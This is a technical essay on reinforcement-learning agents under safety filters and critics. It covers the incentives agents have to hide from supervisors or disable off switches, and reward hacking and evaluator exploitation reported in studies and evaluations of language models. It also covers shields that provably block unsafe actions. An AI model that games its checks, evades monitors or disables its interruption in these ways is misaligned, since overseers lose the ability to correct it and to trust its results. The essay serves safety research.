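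More labelled examples would help, but they become harder to collect as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as:

time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The time was short because an untrained agent constantly tries to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it made only about one attempt per 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. The researchers estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where agents take around 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous rooms.

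### The chosen policy and the executed policy

The Road Runner agent defeated the Blocker by finding an error. An agent can also respond to a filter that makes no errors, for instance by going somewhere the filter doesn't operate. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a framework for both responses, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process:

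P(a | π, s) = the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π.

The chosen policy π, also called the virtual policy, is what the agent would do if nothing interfered. The executed policy, also called the empirical policy, is what actually happens. Suppose a filter makes the agent sample again until it proposes a permitted action. The executed policy then gives each permitted action probability π(a | s)/Z, where Z is the total probability that π gives to permitted actions, and gives every other action probability zero.

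The function may depend on the whole policy, not just the current proposed action. It can therefore represent a supervisor who first tests the policy in a simulation, or one who reads a network's internal activations and lets it proceed only if they look harmless.

An agent can recover reward lost to blocking in two ways. It can steer towards states where blocking is weaker, by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering a block, either by proposing actions that the filter allows or by making its internals look harmless. They call a tendency to learn this an adversarial policy incentive. The word "adversarial" can mislead here, because an agent that complies with a correct filter also avoids being blocked. Reward alone doesn't distinguish actions the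 filter rightly allows from those it wrongly allows.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) gives a simple case of the state incentive. An agent earns reward by staying in one cell of a grid, and a person can press a button that moves it away. If the person uses the button during training, the agent learns to walk to the button, disable it and come back. This earns a total reward of 9,945, slightly less than the agent could earn if nobody interrupted it. If the button were further away, the agent would take much longer to learn this, because it would have to find the whole sequence by chance.

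### What each learning objective does at a junction

Whether an agent develops these incentives depends on its learning algorithm's objective. In an ordinary decision process, the usual objectives all lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt show that they lead to different ones when something modifies the agent's actions.

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between a supervised route, which crosses a forklift lane, and an unsupervised detour. Driving straight across the lane returns 10, but nine times out of ten a filter makes the robot wait, which returns 4. The detour returns 8.

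A reward maximizer picks the policy that earns the most on average with the filter in place. The supervised route earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the agent takes the detour. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy maximizes reward exactly when it is optimal for the process including the modifications, so this objective creates both incentives. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms have this objective because they try out whole policies and keep those that score well. In the example, the detour is better once the filter blocks more than a third of crossings. False alarms count towards that third, so an overcautious filter can lead an agent to avoid the area the filter supervises.

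Bellman optimality, the basis of Q-learning, defines the value of an action as:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. Nothing in this equation refers to the filter. The second proposition follows directly: the solution is the optimal policy for a world without modifications. At the forklift lane, the best action is to drive straight across, which is worth 10 if executed. The learner compares 10 with 8 and stays on the supervised route, where it proposes the fast crossing every time and earns an average of 4.6. It has neither incentive.

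Other algorithms, such as Sarsa, learn the value of the current policy instead of the best possible actions. They use the value of the next action, and Langlois and Everitt point out that "the next action" has two meanings when something can replace it. If the algorithm samples the next action from the chosen policy, the learner ignores the filter, as Q-learning does (their third proposition). If it uses the action that was executed, it learns the true value of the executed policy (their fourth). This second learner values the forklift lane at 4.6 and takes the detour. But when it picks its current action, it compares the options as if each would be executed, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive.

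Suppose the robot has a third option, crossing the lane slowly. This returns 9, and the filter always allows it.

| Objective | Choice at the junction | Proposal at the lane | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Supervised route | Slow crossing | 9 |
| Policy value, executed next action | Detour | Fast crossing, if it went there | 8 |
| Policy value, chosen next action | Supervised route | Fast crossing | 4.6 |
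| Bellman optimality | Supervised route | Fast crossing | 4.6 |

The learner that uses executed actions never benefits from the slow crossing. At the lane it would choose the fast crossing (10) over the slow one (9), so it correctly predicts that going to the lane would earn it 4.6.

That objective may not even have a solution. Langlois and Everitt describe a filter that intervenes only when the policy chooses a particular action with probability 1. At any lower probability, that action has the highest value, so learning pushes its probability towards 1. When the probability reaches 1, the filter substitutes a bad action, and the value of choosing the original action falls below that of an alternative.

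### Learners that get caught and learners that don't

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a tiny environment with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete honestly | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

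If the agent goes to the real task, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a cost of 3.

Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that uses chosen actions learned to go to the real task and exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them. The version of Sarsa that uses executed actions learned to go to the simulation and exploit the flaw there, where nobody intervened. An evolution strategy found the highest-reward policy, which completed the task without exploiting the flaw in simulation and exploited it in reality. Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its runs.

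Q-learning earned the least, close to −3 per episode, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be the preferable kind of agent because its attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. It happened to start with the honest policy because of how it broke ties, and it moved away from that policy even though its actual reward fell. The evolution strategy needed vastly more training data than the others to find its deceptive policy. This is mildly reassuring, but results from a three-state environment don't show how long a large model would need.

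Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable, because an agent that disregards interference with its actions also disregards damage to itself. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions became random. The two algorithms that left an off switch alone also drank the whisky, and the two that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch.

Developers can escape this dilemma by choosing which actions the agent's log records. Q-learning takes an intervention into account if the log records the action the agent proposed, because the intervention's effect then looks like part of the environment. It ignores the intervention if the log records the action that was executed. So a developer could record proposed actions for whisky and executed actions for the off switch. This works only if the intervention depends on what the policy does in the current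 state. A change to the logging code could also unintentionally give a Q-learning robot a reason to avoid supervision. With proposed actions in the log, the robot would value the fast crossing at 4.6, and in the original two-route example it would take the detour.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) re-examine this framework in *Discovering Agents* and note that ignoring how a human may override the agent's decisions is generally suboptimal. An agent that is indifferent to blocking therefore generally falls short of the maximum reward, and in the example with a slow crossing the robot misses almost half of the reward it could get. A developer who switches to an algorithm that gets more reward may remove the agent's indifference without noticing.

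They also question the influence diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to classify incentives, because two systems with different incentives can share the same diagram. They consider such diagrams reliable only if the rules that govern everything except the agent's decisions are fixed independently. Engineers who keep retraining a filter on the agent's latest behaviour would probably break that condition. The criticism doesn't affect the four propositions, because their proofs compare equations and don't use the diagrams.

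### Can a learner ignore a filter that always blocks?

The propositions describe policies that satisfy an objective, but a learning algorithm still has to reach one. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning does so under modified actions if it keeps a separate value for every combination of state and action, its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the environment executes every combination infinitely often. For Sarsa with either chosen or executed actions, the policy must also approach the one that always picks the highest-valued action. With executed actions, a solution must also exist.

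Exploration normally prevents the infinite repetition, because an agent that picks a random action 10% of the time will eventually try every action. But a filter can block the random actions too, so Langlois and Everitt warn that this kind of exploration is no longer sufficient.

A filter that always blocks an action violates the condition, so the theorem does not apply. If the robot never gets across the forklift lane at speed, Q-learning never receives the return of 10, and its estimate for that action stays at its initial value. In the two-route example, if that value is 0, the action with the highest estimate at the lane is waiting, worth 4, so the robot takes the detour. If it is 20, the robot stays on the supervised route and proposes the fast crossing forever. A neural network would instead extrapolate the estimate from similar actions, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

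There is an awkward trade-off here. For Q-learning to be sure of ignoring the filter, the filter must keep letting through some of the actions it exists to stop. Orseau and Armstrong's earlier definition of interruptions, as *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) restates it, includes a number that controls this directly:

executed policy = θI × (interrupting policy) + (1 − θI) × (chosen policy).

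Here I is the probability that an interruption should begin, given the history so far, and θ scales the chance that it takes effect. When θ is below 1, the agent's own choice sometimes goes ahead even if I is 1. These exceptions preserve the learning guarantee, but each one is a real violation. The 2026 work applies the framework to drones whose supervisors take over temporarily, and adds a probability that control returns to the drone after a given number of steps.

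The trade-off matters less if the filter covers every route, because the agent then cannot switch to a less supervised one. The agent may still find actions that the filter misjudges, as the Road Runner agent did.

### Which objective language model training resembles

Most language models learn through policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, and Langlois and Everitt's propositions don't cover these methods. They did test REINFORCE, a simple member of the family, in a problem with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a filter that favours whichever action the policy is least likely to choose. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt say REINFORCE behaves differently from every other algorithm they analysed, and they leave a precise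 account to future work.

The following is therefore inferred from how the updates work, not measured. In a typical setup, the model writes a command, the filter allows or replaces it, and the environment returns a reward. Training then changes the probability of the text the model itself wrote. If the filter's decision depends only on that text and the current state, the filter is in effect part of the environment, and the updates favour whatever earns the most reward with the filter in place. This is close to reward maximization, with both of its incentives. In the two-route example, the detour earns 8 and the supervised route averages 4.6, so training would tend to favour the detour in groups that contain both routes.

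*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes the same arrangement for projection filters in physical control. Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment and train a policy that may still propose unsafe actions, or they can build the filter into the policy, which then gives unsafe actions zero probability.

The resemblance to reward maximization has limits. Training can't reinforce a detour that the model never tries, and the same is true of exploiting a judge's flaws. GRPO also changes the objective somewhat by scaling rewards within each group, as does any KL penalty.

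Record-keeping could matter here as much as in Q-learning. If the developers discard every blocked episode, the only remaining episodes on the supervised route are the ones that returned 10, so training would favour that route and the fast crossing. If the log contains the filter's substitute instead of the model's own command, training would make the substitute more likely whenever it earned an above-average reward, and the model would partly learn to imitate the filter. These updates no longer follow the gradient of the reward, which may be why REINFORCE did so badly in the three-action problem.

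The Road Runner agent's behavior is at least consistent with this account. The agent was trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method that also estimates state values, and it learned to die in ways that the Blocker didn't block and that earned points. But it also received a penalty for each blocked action, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of blocking.

### Removing the shield after training

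*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent trained under a safety filter picks up safe habits and no longer needs the filter after training. The agent played a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples. At each crossing, the filter, called a shield, computed the lowest achievable risk of a near-term collision for each corridor and blocked the corridors where that risk was too high. In some runs, the agent also received a penalty of 100 for each blocked option.

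During training, the agents with a shield earned more reward than those without. To see what they had learned, the researchers ran each agent for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. These are the wins for an agent whose reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
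| Shield, 1% risk limit, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% risk limit, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the four agents played without a shield, the one that had also trained without a shield won the most games and had the fewest collisions. With a shield, all four performed almost equally well, and none lost a game through a collision.

The agents used deep Q-learning, and the results show the problem of missing experience raised by the convergence theorem. An agent that never collides can't learn how bad a collision is, so it may value a dangerous corridor as highly as a safe one. The penalties helped, but not enough to make up the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield penalizes actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, and this danger is harder to learn than that of an immediate crash.

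Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, got a more encouraging result by removing the shield gradually. They trained agents with REINFORCE on six small navigation tasks where the agent can't observe the full state. Some agents lost the shield all at once after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. For others, the probability that the shield was active fell gradually to zero. The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks:

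| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

As the shield was gradually removed, some unsafe actions went through and brought a negative reward, so the agent could learn to avoid them while most were still blocked. An agent that lost its shield all at once had to learn this with no unsafe actions blocked.

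Even when the shield was removed suddenly, agents committed about half as many violations as those that never had one, the reverse of the Snake result. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was gone, whereas the Snake agents played their test games with fixed policies. The navigation tasks also offer so little reward that many unshielded agents never learned them properly. In one task, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one survived long enough to reach the goal. Some of the shield's benefit therefore probably came from helping agents learn the task at all.

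Gradually removing the shield still results in 27 violations on average, so it is suitable only where a few violations are tolerable. Carr and colleagues recommend it mainly for shields that are stricter than necessary.

Further training can also undo what an agent has learned about danger. After Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. It attempted about one catastrophe every 80 episodes, and the attempts stopped completely only when the researchers both froze its weights and made it always choose its most probable action. Agents that were penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes, and in Pong the researchers traced this to the same forgetting.

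Removing the filter could be even worse if the agent has learned to ignore it. The Q-learning robot in the route example always proposes the fast crossing, so without the filter it would drive across the forklift lane every time. Its reward includes no penalty for collisions, so its training gave it no reason to stop.

Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a shield used in training has to stay on in deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives the same advice. It argues that keeping the filter need not reduce the agent's long-run performance, provided the filter stops every unsafe action and restricts the agent no more than necessary.

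## Working around a critic without being trained against it

A filter added after training can't change the policy's weights, and neither can a monitor that reports only to people. A policy can still get past such a critic in three ways. Other training may have given it a habit that the critic happens to misjudge. The critic's verdicts may appear in its context, the record it reads while it works, and lead it to change what it tries next. Or it may have information that a check exists and plan around the check before receiving any verdict.

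Suppose the file agent has fixed weights and encounters a filter for the first time. Earlier training on crowded disks may have taught it to overwrite old files, which this filter rates as harmless. If the filter rejects a deletion, the agent may try other commands and keep using the one that gets through. If its instructions describe the filter, it may choose even its first command to get past the filter.

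The lost files look the same in all three cases, so a log of the damage doesn't show what caused it. Experimenters can find out by changing what the agent sees. The table shows when the harmful behaviour should appear if only one of the three causes is present:

| Condition | Habit | Feedback | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, agent knows nothing of the critic | Yes | No | No |
| First attempt, after a description of the critic | Yes | No | Yes |
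| After several verdicts | About as often as before | Increasingly often | Yes, if the agent knows of the critic |
| After someone clears the verdicts from the context | Yes | No | Yes, if the description remains |

Planning is the hardest cause to isolate. A language model's training data may already cover common checks, or the model may infer from the task that it is being tested, so removing the description of a check may change its behavior little. Describing a check that isn't running is more informative. If the agent's first attempt changes to suit that check, neither habit nor feedback can explain the change.

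### Habits from other training

A habit doesn't change in response to the critic, so the damage is fairly easy to predict. If the file agent overwrites a wanted file in 5% of sessions and the filter misses 82% of these cases, about 4.1% of sessions end in a loss, and that rate stays constant over time. Developers can estimate the overwrite and miss rates from a sample of the agent's ordinary behaviour. The Pong agent that had once earned reward for entering the forbidden zone had such a habit, and the Blocker stopped every attempt.

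There is some evidence that reinforcement learning produces habits that carry over to new checks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on tasks with several steps and tools, where they can exploit the evaluation instead of doing the work. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling model that went through further reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and calls the evidence suggestive. Both models are older than the benchmark, so neither can have been trained against its checks.

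The extra training also changed what R1-Zero can do, and a more capable model may notice more opportunities for exploits. The comparison covers only one pair of models. Because the tasks take several steps, some of the exploits may have been reactions to what the agent saw during the task. Exploit rates on the first step alone would be better evidence of a habit.

A model can develop a habit of working around critics without having trained against a similar one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites 2025 work in which models trained on low-stakes reward hacks went on to exploit rewards in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated tasks.

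### Verdicts that stay in the context

Feedback is more dangerous than habit because it lets the agent search for a harmful command that the filter misses. Suppose the file agent has ten ways to free space, all harmful, and the filter correctly blocks nine of them. An agent that chooses at random and remembers nothing gets a harmful command through in about 5 of 50 attempts. One that remembers its rejections finds the unblocked command after 5.5 attempts on average and then uses it every time, so about 45 of the 50 attempts do damage. Its weights haven't changed, but its distribution over commands has moved a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from where it started. A KL penalty during training would not have limited this shift.

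*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimizing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and optimizing the text of its persistent prompts. It derives a bound on how far an evaluator's errors can mislead each method, and this bound grows with the distance from the starting behaviour. But it also shows that vulnerability depends heavily on where the evaluator's defect lies, so distance alone can't rank the methods, and freezing the weights doesn't guarantee safer behaviour.

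In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) studied loops in which a model's output affects the world, the result enters its context, and the next output responds to it. For example, an agent that wants more engagement on Twitter reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They call this output refinement. In policy refinement, the agent changes its approach after an obstacle. For example, if an account has too little money to pay a bill, the agent may move funds from another account without permission. Testing a model only once on each question would miss both kinds of refinement.

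In another 2024 paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues had one language model edit essays while another acted as an external judge, sending scores and comments back to the first model. Over the rounds, the judge's ratings improved while human-judged quality stagnated or fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same divergence between proxy and true reward, but here it occurred without any training against the judge.

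*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's behavior changes when it gets feedback on its first attempt. In one of their tasks, a model could earn a high reward only by making an unfinished checklist of research work look complete. If the reward was low, the model saw it, reflected on how to do better and tried again in the same context.

GPT-4o mini never gamed the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with feedback. Extra attempts alone can't easily explain the difference. The highest rate consistent with zero successes in 10,000 attempts is about 0.03%, and at that rate only 0.3% of runs with ten separate attempts would succeed. Among GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate with feedback was as high as 97%, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds. These models are now old, and no model could score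 well on the tasks honestly, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave in ordinary work.

Feedback alone didn't lead any model to edit its own reward function, the most serious behaviour in the set. GPT-4o mini did so only after the researchers fine-tuned it on its high-scoring runs from the earlier tasks. This happened in two of three training sequences when those runs included feedback, and in none of three when each run was a single attempt. The comparison is uneven because two of the single-attempt sequences stopped early. Still, the results suggest how a strategy that a model finds in context can become habitual if developers train the model on its best-scoring runs.

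The transcripts give mixed evidence of intent. In some, the model wrote down a plan to deceive and then followed it. In many others it was not coherently deceptive, and it sometimes tried to finish the research even though its instructions said it was too late.

### When the feedback rejects good work

A critic's false alarms can also mislead a model that reads them. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. The model saw one failing test per round and revised its program over eight rounds. Correct hidden tests measured the program's real quality.

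All six models in the study wrote worse programs over successive rounds. GPT-5 tended to satisfy a false test and then undo the change when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from round to round on the unaltered problems.

The researchers had GPT-5 classify the harmful edits, after finding that it agreed with their own labels on 47 of 50. For most models, the largest category was programs that no longer solved the stated problem, which made up 40% to 70% of the edits. The models often treated a false test as evidence that they had misread the task. A model that does this has adapted to the critic's error by accepting the false test too readily, not by trying to evade the critic.

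Reinforcement learning with COBALT, which trains models to revise programs after seeing test results, made the problem worse. After fine-tuning and COBALT training, harmful edits rose from 61 to 196 in one 8-billion-parameter model and from 229 to 855 in another. Part of the increase may have come from the models writing more correct programs that they could then spoil, but their success rates on the unaltered problems rose only by factors of about 1.5 and 1.2. In the second model, about half of the harmful edits after training were special cases that only satisfied a false test, up from about a third. Training the models to rely on test results had apparently made them react more strongly to feedback in context.

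Chen and colleagues then added false tests to the training data, while still rewarding the model for correct programs. Harmful edits fell from 196 to 119 in the first model and from 855 to 85 in the second. The second model's success rate on the altered problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight rounds. Before this change, it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. The model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, which the researchers attribute to greater caution about all feedback, including correct feedback.

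### Agents that learn safety from their context

In-context reinforcement learning trains a policy specifically to adapt to feedback. Developers train it on many tasks and include the record of its earlier episodes in its input. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the policy improves at a new task as the record grows.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to tasks with a cost budget. Their method, SCARED, trains a cost critic alongside the policy and uses one multiplier for all episodes. The policy maximizes:

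total reward − λ × Σ max(0, Cₖ − d),

where Cₖ is the expected cost of episode k and d is the budget. An episode within the budget brings no penalty, however high λ is. The multiplier rises in proportion to the excess in the worst episode and falls when every episode is under budget. Under standard assumptions, Moeini and colleagues prove that if the updates settle, the policy meets the budget in every episode and earns the most reward possible within it. They don't prove that the updates will settle. Training can also apply the updates only to the training tasks, so whether the policy meets the budget on a new task is a question for experiment.

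The cost critic is not used at test time. The policy's inputs are its past states, actions, rewards and costs, and the remaining budget. All the costs come from the simulator and are correct, so there is no critic to work around.

One of the test environments is a grid of 81 squares with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. Each time the agent steps on an obstacle, it incurs a cost of 1. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. Two more environments are navigation tasks in which a robot can't sense goals or hazards from a distance. In the last two, robots have to run at target speeds that were left out of training.

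In all five, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as the record grew. When the researchers gave it a larger budget, its reward increased, and nearly all episodes stayed within whatever budget they set. But SCARED sometimes left much of its budget unused. In a later test on the grid, with budgets of 1 to 15, its average cost was 1.66 and its average return was 0.62, where reaching the goal earns 1.

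That test comes from Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, who brought a learned cost critic back at test time. For each candidate action, several networks estimate the remaining cost of the episode, and the filter uses the highest estimate. If this exceeds the remaining budget by x, the filter multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x), so it makes expensive actions less likely without forbidding them. These are the averages for three of the environments:

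| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return with filter | Cost, SCARED | Cost with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant (running) | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the navigation tasks, the filter initially raised cost but lowered it after the first few episodes. Return fell by 39% on HalfCheetah, where the filter's learned model of the environment was also least accurate. Under the accompanying theorem, the safety margin at the next step is at least the current margin minus the critic's error and a term for prediction error. The theorem doesn't bound those errors, so it doesn't show that a policy adapting around the filter would stay within its budget.

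### A multiplier that adjusts between episodes

A policy can also learn to adapt by imitation. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built a teacher that explores a hidden task while its budget lasts, then uses what it has found. A model trained on the teacher's records learns to do the same. At test time, their method, A-Lag, multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−λĉ), where ĉ is the predicted cost of the next step, and after each episode it applies a Lagrangian update to λ using the cost the agent actually incurred. The update changes no weights and can't raise λ above a preset maximum.

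A-Lag had a lower average cost than the same kind of distilled policy without this adjustment in all five environments. Its final return was lower in four, by 5% to 7% in three and about 18% in Ant. In Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 18.4% of episodes and the comparison policy in 35.6%, but A-Lag's violations were about twice as large, so the average excess over all episodes was the same. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%, but by less.

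The multiplier λ doesn't account for the whole difference either. In Ant, A-Lag's cost was already lower than the comparison policy's with λ held at zero, and letting λ adjust raised A-Lag's cost. For a fixed context, raising λ can't raise the expected predicted cost of the next step. But different actions lead to different contexts, and the cost predictor covers only the next step, so the method doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet its budget.

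### If a fallible critic reported the costs

Outside a simulator, an external critic might have to supply the costs that these agents learn from. An agent whose reported cost reached its budget would then exceed that budget by the cost the critic missed, as with a multiplier updated from a critic's own estimates. The size of the missed cost would depend on what the agent learns. Suppose the shortest route across the grid passes over one obstacle that the critic never reports. The agent would find the route, record it as free of cost and keep using it. Over 50 episodes, the true cost would be close to 50 and the reported cost close to zero. A-Lag's multiplier would fall to zero or stay there, because the reported cost would not exceed the budget.

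As in training, random misses would do less harm than consistent ones. If the critic reported each collision with 80% probability, it would miss an obstacle on three visits in a row only 0.8% of the time. False alarms could last longer, since an agent that avoids a harmless square gathers no more evidence about it.

There appears to be no published experiment that gives a safe in-context learner its costs from a fallible critic. The closest is Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, which corrupts rewards instead of costs. An agent chose among five options for 500 steps, and 40% of the rewards it saw were false. The table shows how much reward it lost compared with always choosing the best option:

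| Agent | Correct rewards | Random shift for each option | Attacker trained against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Trained with attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The random shifts resemble the errors of a fixed critic, which may consistently overrate some actions and underrate others through errors that aren't chosen to do harm. These shifts tripled the original agent's loss. Training with attackers protected well against attackers but not at all against the shifts. However, the shifts could be larger than the real differences between the options, so the results don't show how a critic with ordinary errors would perform.

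SCARED and A-Lag learned from correct costs, so their training gave them no incentive to discount a report. Training on some false reports might help, as it did for the programming models. Results from the agent trained with attackers suggest that the false reports would need to resemble the real critic's errors.

### Knowledge of a check before any verdict

A policy that plans around a critic must have some idea of what the critic will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates this knowledge from its use. Models were given coding tasks in which passing the evaluator's tests could differ from solving the problem. Two language model judges then read each model's written reasoning and separately scored whether the model assessed its solution against the intended task, whether it predicted what the evaluator would accept, and whether it identified a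 way to exploit the difference.

In these tasks, models visibly exploited the evaluator only once direct tests showed that they could model the evaluator. Both abilities appeared only above a certain scale, and in more than one model family. Training on instructions and human feedback seemed to strengthen models' knowledge of the evaluator, while safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it. A low rate of exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know where its critic fails.

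Knowing what will pass a test doesn't show an intent to exploit it either, since a conscientious programmer also predicts which tests a program will pass. Evidence for planning is stronger when a model identifies a gap between the test and the task, says it will use the gap, and then does so on its first attempt. It would be stronger still if the behaviour disappeared when experimenters described a different check. Even then, the finding would concern only that task and wouldn't establish a lasting aim to evade oversight.

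### What evaluators observed in 2026

Reports on the newest agents rarely include such comparisons. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3, and *EvalSafetyGap* says METR also found it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then, in June 2026, METR reported that cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the main measurement almost uninterpretable.

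METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. METR doesn't regard the figures as robust. The spread shows that the model cheated often enough to determine the result, but it isn't by itself evidence of intent, because the cheating could have come from habit, feedback or planning.

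METR's August investigation comes closer to such a claim. It found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a July evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

OpenAI's September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that monitors had more difficulty following the model's behaviour, mostly in adversarial evaluations, where testers create conditions meant to bring out the problem. This is good evidence that the model can be hard to monitor under such conditions, but much weaker evidence that it tries to avoid monitors in ordinary use. A developer who relies on a monitor has reason to worry in either case, because the monitor may miss violations even if the model isn't trying to hide them.

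## Safety filters whose guarantee covers every policy

A policy gets past a critic by finding its errors, so more search usually means more violations. A filter avoids this problem if its designers can prove that it never passes an action that leads to a violation. The proof has to cover every policy, including ones nobody has built yet, and the standard argument does this in a few lines.

### The invariance proof

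*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two sets of states. For a car driving towards a wall, the constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. This includes being two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, although nothing can then prevent the crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the car can still stop in time. If the brakes slow the car by b metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. With b = 8 and the wall 25 metres away, the car is in the safe set at speeds up to 20 metres per second.

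Let the next state be F(s, a, w), where s is the current state, a is the action and w is a disturbance within stated limits, such as a gust of wind. A set S is safe if it contains no violations and if every state s in S has at least one action a for which F(s, a, w) is in S for every allowed w. The same action must work for every allowed disturbance, because the disturbance is still unknown when the filter acts. The filter passes a proposed action only if it keeps the next state in S for every allowed w, and otherwise substitutes one that does.

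The proof is by induction. The system starts in S. If it is in S at step t, the filter executes an action that keeps it in S at step t + 1 under every allowed disturbance. The system therefore stays in S forever, and S contains no violations.

The proof doesn't depend on the policy's skill or aims. Whether the policy is random, highly skilled or trying to hit the wall, the filter executes only actions that keep the system in S. Searching longer doesn't get an unsafe plan through either. In the earlier example, a planner with 100,000 unsafe plans probably got one through because each had a small chance of passing, but with this filter that chance is zero.

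Hobbs and colleagues point out that because the guarantee covers every policy, engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the controller behind it. They describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to predict the aircraft's path, but it didn't need to determine why the aircraft was diving. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself, and recommend such filters as extra protection.

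### Shields computed from a specification

Building a safety filter requires finding the safe set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute it automatically from a specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold over time.

Their main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every new valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent controls the valve and learns to save energy.

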